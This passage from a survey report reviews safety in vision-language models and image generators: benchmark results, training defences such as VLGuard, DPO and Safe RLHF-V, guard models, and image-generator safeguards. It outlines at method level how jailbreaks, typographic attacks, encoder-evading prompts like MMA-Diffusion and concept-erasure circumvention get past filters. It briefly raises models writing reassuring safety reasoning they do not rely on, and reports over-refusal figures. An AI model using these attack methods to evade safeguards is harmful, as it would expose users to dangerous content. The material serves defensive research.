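All three changes are in the same direction, but only the first is large, and Claude's is small enough that it may be chance. Meta did not release Llama 3.2 Vision with a reasoning mode, so someone else probably retrained the model to produce the reasoning version. That retraining may have damaged its refusals, as training on image conversations did in earlier models. Models can still do well with reasoning on. Claude 4 Sonnet, tested that way, had the best overall score of the 17 models and gave harmful answers 11.9% of the time.

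A model's visible reasoning can be more or less harmful than its final answer. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning was harmful in 17% of cases and its answers in 34%. For the large Qwen3-VL model, the reasoning was harmful in 20% of cases and the answers in 15%, so the model dropped some of the harmful material before it replied. *SafeMLRM* reported similar self-correction in about 16% of cases where the reasoning was already harmful. A test that checks only the reasoning or only the answer would misjudge both models.

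A harmful request in a video could be spread over several frames, each harmless when viewed alone, or could depend on the order of events. A filter that checks frames one at a time would have the same weakness as one that checks text and pictures separately. The test sets used in these studies contain still pictures, so their results do not show how often models fail on video. The nearest evidence comes from MIS, a test set in which the danger appears only when a model connects several pictures. A 2026 evaluation of leading models included MIS.

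### Six models in January 2026

Ma, Wang and colleagues tested six models in January 2026 for *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (2026, title shortened). Most were at Fudan University in Shanghai, and some were also at the Shanghai Innovation Institute. Others were at Deakin University in Australia and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

Four of the six models accept both text and images. The figures below are safe rates, the share of answers that the judge labeled harmless, so higher is better. For most tests, the judge was Qwen3Guard, a text classifier made by Alibaba, which also makes Qwen3-VL. "Standard" tests contain harmful or sensitive requests without a jailbreak.

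| Test | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, standard | 91.6% | 88.1% | 80.2% | 66.6% |
| Images and text, standard | 92.1% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 68.0% |
| Text, attacks | 54.3% | 41.2% | 33.4% | 46.4% |
| Images and text, attacks | 97.2% | 75.4% | 78.9% | 68.3% |

Ma and colleagues tested text and image attacks too differently for the results to be compared. Every model appeared to resist image attacks better, but this is not good evidence against the view that images expose a special weakness. For text, they ran 30 attack methods, some of which adapt over several turns of conversation, on 100 harmful requests. For images, they used three published collections of fixed examples, because creating new adversarial pictures was slow and unreliable. Developers may have trained their models on those examples or similar ones.

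The report's most alarming number also comes from text-only tests. GPT-5.2 resisted all 30 methods on only 6% of the requests, and the other three models did so on 4% or fewer. The evaluation includes no comparable worst-case figure for images.

The standard tests are better evidence of what text-only testing misses. Qwen3-VL's text average is low mainly because it scored 45% on a test of social bias. It averaged 89% on the other four text tests, one point behind GPT-5.2, so a developer who relied on those four would think the models about equally safe. With images, GPT-5.2 led by nine points on the standard tests and by 38 on VLJailbreakBench, the hardest attack collection, where it scored 98.5% and Qwen3-VL scored 60.6%.

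The text tests still matched some of the image results. Excluding the bias test, they rank the four models in the same order as the standard image tests. The text attacks also showed that Qwen3-VL was weaker than GPT-5.2. But they would have misled a developer about Grok, which came second against text attacks and last against image attacks. The difference in methods may explain that gap too.

The standard image tests vary widely in difficulty:

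| Test set | What it requires | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemeSafetyBench | Understanding what a meme implies | 88.7% | 72.9% | 80.7% | 55.4% |
| MIS | Connecting several pictures | 90.2% | 80.2% | 74.5% | 65.1% |
| USB-SafeBench | Recognising many types of harm | 92.7% | 82.0% | 79.9% | 64.0% |
| SIUO | Combining harmless text with a harmless picture | 97.0% | 95.1% | 98.2% | 87.4% |

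The judge used by Ma and colleagues casts doubt on their conclusion that high SIUO scores show models have largely solved the problem of harmless images and text that are harmful in combination. The judge, Qwen3Guard, reads only text, but in this test the picture is what makes an answer harmful. It would rate advice on winning someone's trust as harmless whoever was in the photograph. Irrelevant answers also count as safe, and Shi and colleagues found that such answers were common when the image and text each looked harmless.

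The remaining two models, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, generate images, and they did worse than the chat models. Under attack, 54% of Nano Banana Pro's responses and 20% of Seedream's were safe. On standard requests, both models refused about 21% of the time, but Seedream made more unsafe pictures when it did not refuse.

### What has changed since 2023

Ma and colleagues reused all 5,040 samples of *MM-SafetyBench*, so their results can be roughly compared with earlier ones. In 2023, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model gave unsafe answers about 63% of the time, averaged over scenarios and image types. In 2026, the rates were 5% for GPT-5.2, 10% for Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL, and 15% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

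Some of that fall must come from the change of judge. The 2023 judge penalised political opinions and professional advice without a disclaimer, which Qwen3Guard may well accept, and those scenarios make up 42% of the samples. If Qwen3Guard passed every answer in them, all of Qwen3-VL's unsafe answers would come from the other 58%, and its unsafe rate there would be 10.06% ÷ 0.58, or about 17%, compared with about 42% for LLaVA-1.5. So the improvement is probably real even on this unfavourable assumption, and it is not limited to closed products, since Qwen3-VL has public weights.

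Simple typographic attacks have therefore become much less effective against the best-trained models. Progress is uneven, though, and older open models remain in use. In tests by Shi and colleagues, DeepSeek-VL2 gave harmful answers 56% of the time and the InternVL2.5 models between 29% and 40%. Larger models were not reliably safer, since the largest InternVL model did slightly worse than the middle one. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 34% in the same study is also far above its rate on *MM-SafetyBench*, so a good score on a well-known test set does not guarantee a good score on a new one.

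Attacks written with the help of other models remain effective. On VLJailbreakBench, which consists of such attacks, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL gave unsafe answers almost 40% of the time and Grok more than half the time, while GPT-5.2 did so less than 2% of the time. Yan and colleagues' image attack, published a month later, made five attempts at each request and succeeded far more often, which suggests that fixed sets of test examples understate what a determined attacker can do.

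The models also have persistent trouble with implied meaning. Three of the four got their lowest standard image score on memes, and these failures can occur without an attack. In one case, when a user asked Gemini 3 Pro to infer people's caste from their appearance, it confirmed the stereotype instead of questioning it. OpenAI, Google and xAI have released newer models since January, and these rates may not hold for them.

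## Safety training and defences for vision-language models

Better safety training is probably one reason leading vision-language models now resist simple image attacks that worked in 2023. Researchers first developed most of the published training methods for text, then adapted them by adding images to the examples. Ye and colleagues divide defences by when they act. A developer can retrain the model, or leave its weights unchanged and check or alter its inputs and outputs while it answers.

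### How training on images weakens a safe model

Training on conversations about images can make a language model less likely to refuse typed requests. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, measured this by sending the same text to language models and to the vision-language models built from them. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance. Four of the five authors worked at the University of Edinburgh and one at EPFL in Switzerland.

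| Share of questions answered, text only | Vicuna | LLaVA-1.5, built on Vicuna | Llama 2 | MiniGPT-v2, built on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, harmful instructions | 3.3% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| AdvBench, with added text that pushes the model to agree | 69.4% | 78.3% | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| XSTest, harmful questions | 9.5% | 26.5% | 3.0% | 16.5% |
| XSTest, harmless questions | 74.0% | 91.2% | 68.4% | 88.8% |

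AdvBench is a public set of harmful instructions. XSTest has 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones that resemble them, such as how to "kill" a computer process, so it also measures over-refusal. After training on images, both models were less safe because they answered more harmful questions, but they also refused fewer harmless ones.

Harmful training data caused part of LLaVA's loss of safety. Meta's Llama Guard classifier flagged 247 of its training samples as unsafe, including sexual material and jailbreak prompts. After Zong and colleagues removed these samples and retrained the model, it still answered 22.5% of XSTest's harmful questions, compared with 26.5% for the original LLaVA and 9.5% for Vicuna, so most of the damage had another cause.

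Sources disagree about whether retraining fewer weights limits the damage to safety. Ye and colleagues say models lose more safety as developers retrain more of their weights. But in the Edinburgh tests, versions of LLaVA trained through a small set of added weights were less safe than fully retrained ones. Removing the flagged samples mostly eliminated the difference, which suggests that the smaller set of weights had absorbed the harmful samples more readily.

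Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, found that the picture itself had a much larger effect. They used VLSafe, an existing dataset that pairs 1,110 harmful typed questions with harmless pictures. Four of the five models they tested gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with the pictures, but all five did so nearly 100% of the time without them. They conclude that the models keep their original ability to refuse, but that image features suppress it.

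The two findings are compatible. LLaVA still refused about 94% of AdvBench's plain instructions in the Edinburgh tests, so training had done only modest lasting damage to its refusals of plain text. But the findings point to different remedies. A model that has lost the ability to refuse needs more training, while one that refuses only when the input has no image might not need any.

### Supervised training on pictures and refusals

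The simplest remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model examples of good answers. For each example, a computer adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −log (probability that the model gives the good answer, given the picture and the instruction)

Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a dataset of 2,000 training images with about 3,000 instructions and answers written by GPT-4V. Each of the 977 harmful pictures has one instruction, with an answer that explains why the picture is harmful. Each of the 1,023 harmless pictures has two instructions, one harmless and one harmful, so the model can't learn to decide whether a request is harmful from the picture alone.

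The researchers trained existing models on VLGuard together with 5,000 ordinary examples from each model's original training data. Training the smaller LLaVA-1.5 took less than an hour on two high-end processors. The figures below are attack success rates.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5, before | After | MiniGPT-v2, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful words drawn in a picture | 90.4% | 0.0% | 93.6% | 2.0% |
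| Harmful picture | 72.6% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 12.4% |
| Harmless picture, harmful instruction | 87.5% | 0.9% | 88.2% | 5.2% |
| AdvBench text with a push to agree | 78.3% | 13.1% | 22.5% | 4.8% |

The first test is the typographic attack by Gong and colleagues, which was developed separately from VLGuard. The next two use VLGuard's own test images, which resemble its training images. In an experiment with 500 images, Zong and colleagues left privacy out of the training data, but the trained model still refused all the harmful privacy images in the test. Attackers who could compute adversarial perturbations from the model's weights still made it more harmful, though less so than the original model.

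Retraining did not make LLaVA's answers to harmless requests noticeably worse. In a blind comparison of only 30 samples, three human evaluators preferred the retrained model's answers 55% of the time. The model's average score on general vision-language tests rose from 61.4 to 62.8.

Those scores hide a real cost in over-refusal, which XSTest shows clearly. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of questions.

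| Model | Harmful questions answered, of 200 | Harmless questions answered, of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, the original language model | 19 | 185 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 53 | 228 |
| LLaVA-1.5 trained on VLGuard alone | 0 | 104 |
| LLaVA-1.5 trained on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples | 12 | 202 |

Training on safety data alone stopped all 53 harmful answers, but it also stopped 124 harmless ones. The model's average on the general tests stayed about the same, at 61.6, so a developer who looked only at that average would have missed the loss of harmless answers. Adding ordinary examples brought back 98 harmless answers and 12 harmful ones, so the final version gave 41 fewer harmful answers and 26 fewer harmless ones than the original LLaVA. It also did better than Vicuna on both measures.

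Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often people ask each kind of question and how much damage a harmful answer does. The Chinese standard described earlier allows a service to refuse at most 5% of the questions it should answer. On XSTest, the retrained LLaVA refused 19%, and even the original refused 9%. But XSTest uses deliberately confusing questions, so the same model might pass with an ordinary question bank. XSTest also contains no pictures, so it doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless photographs.

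### Preference training on pictures

Preference training shows a model both good answers and worse ones, whereas supervised training shows it only good ones. *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), from the University of Science and Technology of China, Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, introduced a dataset for preference training. It has 100,788 samples, each with a picture, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

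Nearly all the work of building the preference dataset was automated. Google's Gemini models wrote the questions, and 12 models, some much less safe than others, answered them. GPT-4V then chose the better answer in each pair for harmlessness and helpfulness. It judged each pair in both orders, and only consistent choices were kept. A separate classifier still rated 11.7% of the preferred answers as unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones.

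One of the two training methods that Zhang and colleagues tried is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which reduces this loss, averaged over all samples:

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

- x is the picture and the question together.
- y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model does.
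- β sets how heavily changes from the original model count. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1 when they retrained all the weights of the connector and language model.
- σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1: σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the bracket is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer ten times more likely and the rejected one ten times less likely, the bracket rises to about 4.6 and the loss falls to about 0.49. The other method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses a separate reward model, which scores answers as in the chatbot training described earlier.

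The table gives attack success rates before and after DPO. The last column shows the share of unsafe answers on HarmEval, the team's own test of 265 questions.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench | AdvBench with a push to agree | HarmEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20.5% → 0.6% | 99.8% → 0.0% | 44.2% → 0.0% |
| InternLM-XComposer | 16.2% → 1.0% | 97.9% → 0.4% | 26.0% → 0.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 14.3% → 1.6% | 72.7% → 4.6% | 7.6% → 3.0% |

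The rates after training are more convincing than the size of the improvement, because other groups measured very different starting points. Zhang and colleagues report that the original LLaVA-1.5 complied with 98% of AdvBench's plain instructions, whereas Zong and colleagues report 6%. On *MM-SafetyBench* questions with harmful words drawn in the picture, the same model complied 23% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' tests but 52% in Gou and colleagues' tests on a selection of the benchmark's scenarios. Differences in prompts, judges or samples could explain these gaps. SPA-VL's *MM-SafetyBench* rates are all multiples of 1/168, so its tests apparently used only 168 samples for each type of question.

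Preference training needed more data than VLGuard. With 1,000 samples, DPO barely changed LLaVA's *MM-SafetyBench* rate, leaving it at 18.8%. The rate fell to 4.5% with 5,000 samples and 0.6% with 30,000. Varied answers also helped, apparently because a model learns little about what to avoid if it never sees a bad answer. When trained on pairs from only the three safest models, LLaVA still complied with 65% of AdvBench's instructions that included a push to agree, compared with 7% when trained on pairs from all 12.

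The team also compared training only the language model with training both it and the connector. When the connector was trained too, the DPO version of LLaVA complied with 1.2% of *MM-SafetyBench* requests that combined drawn words with a generated picture, compared with 5.4% when it was not. The two versions were nearly identical on text. This fits the idea that some of the weakness lies in how the connector passes pictures to the language model, though the difference is only about seven answers out of 168.

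Zhang and colleagues say that general ability did not decline significantly, but the DPO version of LLaVA fell from 85.9 to 78.6 on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture. Its score for reading text in pictures fell from 46.1 to 43.1, while its score on questions from blind users rose from 54.0 to 57.0. The version trained with PPO on 90,000 samples fell less on POPE, to 82.1. Ratings of helpfulness rose as the team added data, but its evaluation includes no dedicated test of over-refusal.

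### A separate cost for harm

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Peking University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, labelled the usefulness and safety of answers separately. A single preference label combines the two, but a bare refusal may be the safest answer and the least useful one.

The BeaverTails-V dataset draws on 32,000 prompts about images, in 20 categories of harm. Its safety scale runs from −3 to 3. Bare refusals score 0 or 1, while answers that warn the user and give responsible advice score 2 or 3, so the training favours redirecting a request over just refusing it.

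From these labels, Ji and colleagues trained a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. The chat model then has to satisfy

maximise the average of R(y, x), subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0

where x is the picture and prompt and y is the model's answer. A positive cost means that an answer is harmful. A computer can't easily apply such a strict limit to every possible answer, so it works with averages and adds a penalty:

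min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −J_R(θ) + λ J_C(θ) ]

Here θ stands for the chat model's weights, J_R for its average reward, J_C for its average cost and λ for the size of the penalty. After each step, the computer updates λ:

new λ = λ − α( b − J_C ), kept between 0 and a fixed maximum

where b is the permitted cost and α is the step size. Suppose b is 0, α is 0.1 and λ is 1. If the average cost is 2, λ rises to 1.2 and harm counts for more. If the cost then falls to −1, λ drops to 1.1 and helpfulness regains some weight. In practice, λ rose quickly to its maximum, stayed there while unsafe answers became rarer, and eventually fell to zero. Without the maximum, training could collapse. With a fixed λ, results depended heavily on its value, and in extreme cases the model produced gibberish.

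Ji and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare each trained model's answers with the original model's, so a score of 50% means no change. The table shows their results averaged over five test sets.

| Model | Wins on safety | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 67.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2-VL | 70.7% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 66.7% | 67.1% |

The abstract claims gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. These appear to be relative increases over a 50% win rate, which would make the win rates about 67%, close to those reported for LLaVA-1.6. Win rates don't show how often a model still complies with harmful requests. Before training, the attack success rate on BeaverTails-V was 56.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and 27.6% for Qwen2-VL, but the main comparison doesn't include attack success rates after training.

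Balancing helpfulness and safety also made the model less safe than training for safety alone. On BeaverTails-V, a LLaVA-1.5 model trained with PPO only for safety won 95.7% of the safety comparisons, against 57.9% for the balanced version. Developers who care mainly about blocking harm might prefer the safety-only model. The cost model is another limit, since it ranked the safety of two answers correctly only about 80% of the time even after 30,000 training samples. Harm was evidently harder to learn from examples than helpfulness, since with 5,000 samples the cost model reached 54.5% accuracy, barely better than chance, while the reward model already reached 82.2%.

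### Turning the picture into text

Gou and colleagues tried to restore a model's existing refusals without retraining it. Their method, called ECSO, has four steps:

1. The model answers the request as usual.
2. It judges whether its own answer is harmful. If not, the user receives that answer.
3. If so, the model describes the picture in words, with the user's question in mind.
4. It answers again from the question and the description, without the picture.

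The method depends on models being better at recognising harmful answers than at avoiding them. LLaVA itself correctly classified more than 95% of 1,000 answers from LLaVA-1.5, half of them harmful, as harmful or harmless.

On eight *MM-SafetyBench* scenarios, ECSO cut LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate from 52% to 10% when the picture contained the harmful words, and from 51% to 14% when a generated picture was added to the words. When the picture showed only the subject, the rate fell from 15% to 5%. The 52% and 51% starting rates are averages calculated from the paper's scenario results, because its printed averages don't match those results.

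ECSO made the models only slightly less useful. Across five models and three general tests, it wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.6% of harmless requests, and the model still tried to answer those from its description of the image. LLaVA's score on one general test fell from 64.6 to 64.2. However, every request needs two passes through the model, and flagged requests need four, which makes the system slower and more expensive to run.

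Removing the picture may matter less than Gou and colleagues suggest. The final step also tells the model to answer harmlessly and ethically, which probably explains why ECSO did better than typed questions alone. On the 1,110 harmful questions with harmless pictures, ECSO raised LLaVA's rate of harmless answers by 71.3 points to 91.8%. When the researchers left the picture in during the final step, the rate was still 85.6%, so most of the gain on that test came from the self-check, the description and the instruction. Leaving the picture in lowered the rate more on *MM-SafetyBench*, where the picture itself contains the harmful content.

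ECSO can also produce training data. When Gou and colleagues replaced VLGuard's answers with answers from ECSO and retrained LLaVA, the retrained model was safer than one trained on the original answers.

### Guard models that read images

A guard model is a separate classifier that checks requests and answers. Ji and colleagues trained Beaver-Guard-V, a guard model that reads images as well as text, on their own dataset and compared it with Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision.

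| Guard model | Correct overall | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 64% | 84% | 71% |
| Beaver-Guard-V, safe or unsafe | 78% | 93% | 47% |
| Beaver-Guard-V, with levels of severity | 85% | 87% | 20% |

Beaver-Guard-V has an advantage on this test set, which comes from the same collection as its training data. But it also led on SPA-VL and *MM-SafetyBench*, with 85% to 90% correct against 64% to 70%. When the guard rejected unsafe answers and made the chat model try again, up to five times, average safety improved by 40.9%.

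A false-alarm rate of 20% would still be a serious problem in a product. If 50 of 1,000 exchanges were harmful, the best version would catch about 44 of them but also flag 190 harmless ones, so about four out of five alarms would be false. Everyday conversations are probably easier to classify than this test set, which would reduce the number of false alarms. A company could also use the severity levels to block only the worst cases.

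### Defences from late 2025 and 2026

*GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents another method that needs no retraining. The method compares small patches of a picture with descriptions of unsafe content, which helps it find a harmful detail in a crowded scene. It then strengthens the model's attention to a safety instruction throughout its answer. In tests on six models, the method cut unsafe responses by up to 39% on SPA-VL, and a general question-answering score rose from 78.51% to 79.21%.

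Research on defences for reasoning models that handle images is still at an early stage, according to the survey *From Perception to Reasoning* (2025). Several recent methods train the reasoning itself:

- *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) uses reinforcement learning and a dataset called QI-Safe-10K to teach a model to reflect on its reasoning and correct it. Its developers claim better safety than larger open models and results on a par with leading closed ones.
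- *SafeGRPO* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning, with rules that govern the reward.
- *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) has the model work through set steps of perception, reasoning and decision, leaving a record that people can audit.

An auditable record of a model's reasoning is useful only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model could learn to write reassuring safety steps without relying on them, so reasoning that looks good is weaker evidence of safety than a drop in harmful answers.

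*Seeing Through Conflicts* (September 2026) presents a method for training a model to follow the right instruction when instructions from different sources conflict. It gives detailed results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a current open model. GPT-5.4-mini scored answers to 500 disguised harmful requests from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful).

| Score | Original model | With a system prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
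| 1 | 16.4% | 18.8% | 55.4% |
| 2 or 3 | 26.4% | 28.4% | 20.2% |
| 4 | 44.0% | 41.4% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 13.2% | 11.4% | 4.4% |

The reported attack success rate, which counts only answers that score 5, falls from 13.2% to 4.4% with training. If answers that score 4 also count, it falls from 57.2% to 24.4%. The training clearly helps by either measure, but the original model looks far safer when only answers that score 5 count.

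Training did less well in a second test, which disguised the requests in another way. It lowered the average score from 3.72 to 3.01, but a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) lowered the untrained model's score to 3.00. About 51% of the trained model's answers scored 4 or 5, compared with 33% for the original model with the system prompt. These percentages cover only the requests that each model decoded, and the trained model decoded more of them (476 against 386), so part of the difference may reflect its better reading of the disguised requests.

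### Where the methods came from

| Method | First posted | Institutions | Text method behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | February 2024 | Edinburgh, EPFL | Supervised training on refusals |
| ECSO | March 2024 | Southern University of Science and Technology (Shenzhen), Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Huawei | The language model's own refusals |
| SPA-VL | June 2024 | University of Science and Technology of China, Fudan, Shanghai AI Laboratory | DPO and PPO |
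| Safe RLHF-V | March 2025 | Peking University, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Safe RLHF |

Three of these four methods are Chinese-affiliated, but researchers in the United States developed DPO and PPO. The constrained method also has origins in Chinese research on language models. Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang, who co-wrote the image version, had worked on *Safe RLHF* (2023), which used separate reward and cost models to train language models. They came to image safety from research on training chatbots, so the explanation based on computer vision fits this work less well than it fits the early attacks on Bard.

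At the Shanghai laboratory, attack research evidently led to defence research within months. Yu Qiao co-wrote *MM-SafetyBench* and later *SPA-VL*, and the SPA-VL team used MM-SafetyBench to test its models.

State demand had little visible influence on the training data. Zhang and colleagues took their detailed harm categories mainly from the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, and used American models to write questions and choose answers. A Chinese company would have to add examples covering risks such as separatism to meet the national standard.

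### Use in released models

There is little public evidence that companies use these particular methods. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes a second-hand account of how Alibaba trained Qwen3-VL, first with supervised training on long chains of reasoning and then with reinforcement learning for human preferences and logical consistency. The research follows the same broad sequence, but developers everywhere train chat models this way. The account mentions no training on image-text refusals and no separate penalty for harm, though such a short summary could easily omit them.

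The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes Alibaba's text classifier, cites two text preference datasets (BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF) and MLLMGuard, a safety test for vision-language models. These citations show that Alibaba's researchers know this literature, but not that they trained a model on the data.

Other links are institutional. The Shanghai laboratory makes InternLM-XComposer, one of the models that the SPA-VL team made safer, and could easily use the team's data in its own releases. Huawei researchers helped develop ECSO, which a company could add to an existing product without retraining. Both sets of published results come from experimental versions, so they don't show what the public versions contain.

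## Making image and video generators safe

The harm from an image-generation model is in the picture itself, and the refusal training described in the previous section is of little direct use. Developers instead try to stop harmful pictures at five points: the training data, the user's description (the prompt), the generation process, the model's weights, and the finished picture.

Most early research on these defences used Stable Diffusion. Stability AI released the model's weights publicly in August 2022, so outsiders could both study its safeguards and remove them.

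### Filtering the training data

In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) of ETH Zurich and the Centre for the Governance of AI expected that carefully selecting training data would prevent misuse much better than any filter on finished pictures. A model trained without explicit pictures should rarely be able to make them.

Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data without explicit pictures, using about 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) gave versions 1.4 and 2.0 all 4,703 prompts in the public I2P set. An automatic detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, so the retraining had removed only about half of them.

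In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, working mainly at German institutions including TU Darmstadt, advised against removing all inappropriate images from training data. They argued that a model needs some knowledge of such material to steer away from it. Their own results weaken this argument, because steering worked even better on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, than on version 1.4.

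*Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 generated nude figures when a prompt contained certain words associated with erotic art, even if the user asked for clothes. The newer SD-XL did not, but Stability AI has not disclosed how it filtered that model's training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from filtering.

### Checking the prompt

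The simplest prompt filter looks for offensive words, but harmful pictures often come from inoffensive prompts. Schramowski and colleagues built the I2P benchmark from prompts that people had used with Stable Diffusion, on seven subjects such as violence, self-harm and sexual content. A standard text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, but image classifiers judged 39% of the resulting pictures inappropriate.

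Some of these pictures reflect biases in the training data. When the researchers combined each of 50 country names with the neutral word "body", more than 75% of the pictures for Japan contained nudity, compared with an average of 35%. A user could receive an explicit picture without asking for one, and a word filter would not block the prompt because it contains no explicit words.

Other users avoid banned words on purpose. The filter checks the words of a prompt, but the model generates an image from the vectors that a text encoder produces from those words, and a harmless-looking prompt can produce vectors similar to those of a banned one. MMA-Diffusion, an attack that Yijun Yang and colleagues posted in November 2023, relies on this. *AEIOU* (2024) explains that the attack adjusts a prompt until the text encoder represents it much like an explicit description, while leaving out the obvious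 words. Other attacks search for substitute wordings directly, and *AEIOU* warns that a defence against one kind of attack may not stop another.

Yang and colleagues also developed a defence, GuardT2I, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. It analyses the text encoder's vectors, according to *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024). This addresses the weakness directly, because a disguised prompt works only if its vectors still lead to a harmful picture.

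Developers can also retrain the text encoder. In *Safe-CLIP* (2023), a retrained encoder lowered the share of inappropriate images generated from I2P prompts by 13.5 percentage points.

*SafeGuider* (2025) compared several defences and found that external prompt filters over-refused, blocking some harmless prompts. Methods that act inside the model always returned a picture, although a returned picture may still be poor.

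### Steering during generation

Safe latent diffusion, the defence that Schramowski and colleagues proposed, works while the model removes noise from a picture. At each step, a diffusion model normally makes one estimate of the noise with the prompt and one without it. The difference shows which way the prompt pulls the picture, and the model exaggerates that pull to follow the prompt closely. Safe latent diffusion adds a third estimate, based on a fixed list of unwanted subjects:

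guided estimate = ε(z, t) + s [ ε(z, e, t) − ε(z, t) − γ ]

γ = μ [ ε(z, u, t) − ε(z, t) ]

As before, z is the noisy picture, e the encoded prompt and t the step number, while ε(z, t) is the estimate without text. u is the encoded list of unwanted subjects, and s sets how strongly the prompt influences the picture. The correction γ pushes the picture away from the unwanted subjects. Its strength μ is zero for parts of the picture that are not moving towards them, so harmless parts change little.

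The table shows results for four strengths. FID measures how far a model's pictures differ statistically from real photographs, so lower is better.

| Setting | Inappropriate pictures | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 9% | 18.76 |

The researchers believe most of the remaining 9% were false alarms. If the classifiers wrongly flagged 9% of harmless pictures and missed no harmful ones, the true rate fell from about 33% to almost zero. FID got worse, but participants in a user study rated the steered pictures as good as or better than the originals about 63% of the time. The method needs no retraining, but whoever runs the model can leave it out.

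### Concept erasure

Gandikota and colleagues, from Northeastern University and MIT, wanted a safeguard that would survive publication of the weights. Their method uses two copies of a model, one frozen and one in training, and the name of a concept to remove, such as "nudity". It needs no new pictures, because the frozen copy already represents the concept. Training moves the new copy's noise estimate towards this target:

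ε_new(z, c, t) → ε_old(z, t) − η [ ε_old(z, c, t) − ε_old(z, t) ]

In this formula, c is the encoded name of the concept and η is the strength of the erasure. The bracketed term gives the direction in which the concept pulls the picture, and the minus sign reverses it. Suppose the frozen copy estimates one noise value as 0.30 without text and 0.50 with the concept. The concept adds 0.20, so with η = 1 the target is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. After training, a request for the concept pushes the picture away from it.

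The choice of which weights to change also matters. The researchers erased an artist's style by changing only the layers that connect the picture to the prompt, which had little effect on other styles. They changed the remaining layers to erase nudity, because the model often drew it even when the prompt didn't mention it.

With η = 1, the number of I2P pictures with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134. Stronger erasure removed more nudity but also damaged pictures of ordinary objects, so a classifier recognised them less often.

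| Strength (η) | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Erasing one concept from an image generator can damage others because concepts overlap. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) reports that erasing "nudity" worsens pictures of "woman" and "person". It reports the same side effect for a common variant of erasure, which trains the model to treat the unwanted concept like a neutral prompt such as "a photo".

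Erasure can also be superficial. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, a classifier's recognition rate for the erased objects fell from 78% to 13% on average. For churches, it fell only from 74% to 54%. In some cases the model stopped drawing crosses but kept drawing the buildings.

### How erased concepts come back

Gandikota and colleagues claimed that users could not circumvent concept erasure even with access to the model's weights. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) challenged that claim five months later. *Awesome-Jailbreak-against-Multimodal-Generative-Models* lists three more papers on the weaknesses of such methods, dated September and October 2023. Two of them, Prompting4Debugging and Ring-A-Bell, found prompts that still made models produce unsafe images after erasure. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable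 are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023) criticises Prompting4Debugging for requiring access to the model's weights.

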